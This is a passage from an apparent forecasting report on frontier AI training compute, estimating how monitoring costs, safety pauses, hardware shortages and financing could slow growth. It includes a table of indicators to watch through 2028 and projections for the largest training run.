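No outside estimate of training compute is accurate enough to detect that. OpenAI's new monitoring may have a slightly larger effect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it adds an estimated 20% to the cost of inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so the same machines would produce up to a sixth fewer attempts at training tasks. Growth of 4x a year would make up for a loss of one sixth in about seven weeks.

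A six-month pause would halve the training compute reached by any given date. Fortune reports that after the Hugging Face attack, safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development. Even a long pause would reduce spending much less than training, at least at first, because laboratories must pay for much of their contracted capacity whether or not they use it.

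### Evidence to watch for by the end of 2028

| Reason growth might slow | Quantity affected | Evidence of a slowdown | Evidence of continued growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs reach their maximum length | Training compute | Runs stay under six months and clusters grow less than 3.4x a year | Clusters grow 4x a year or more |
| Shortages of power, chips or memory | Capacity, then training compute | The two sites due around the end of 2027 open a year late; chip sales grow less than 2.5x a year even with Rubin | The sites open on time; chip sales speed up |
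| Lack of money | Spending, then capacity | Lenders refuse new debt even with suppliers' guarantees | Lenders accept more debt without guarantees |
| Better uses for the machines | Training compute | Capacity triples each year while the largest run barely grows | The largest run takes a rising share of capacity |
| Poor returns from reinforcement learning | Training compute, then spending | Developers cut back on it and models improve more slowly | Larger runs keep producing clearly better models |
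| Safety pauses | Training compute | Several laboratories stop for months | Pauses remain short and limited to one company |

The most direct test would be the size of the largest run at the end of 2028. If compute grows 4x a year from the central estimate for Astra, 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that run would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If runs get no longer and clusters grow 2.4x a year, it would use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If spending stays flat and chips improve 1.5x a year, it would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

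These outcomes differ by factors of about three, which is too little for Epoch AI's "Speculative" estimates to distinguish, since those can be wrong by a factor of 31. Outsiders would need at least one leading developer to publish how many chips it used and for how long.
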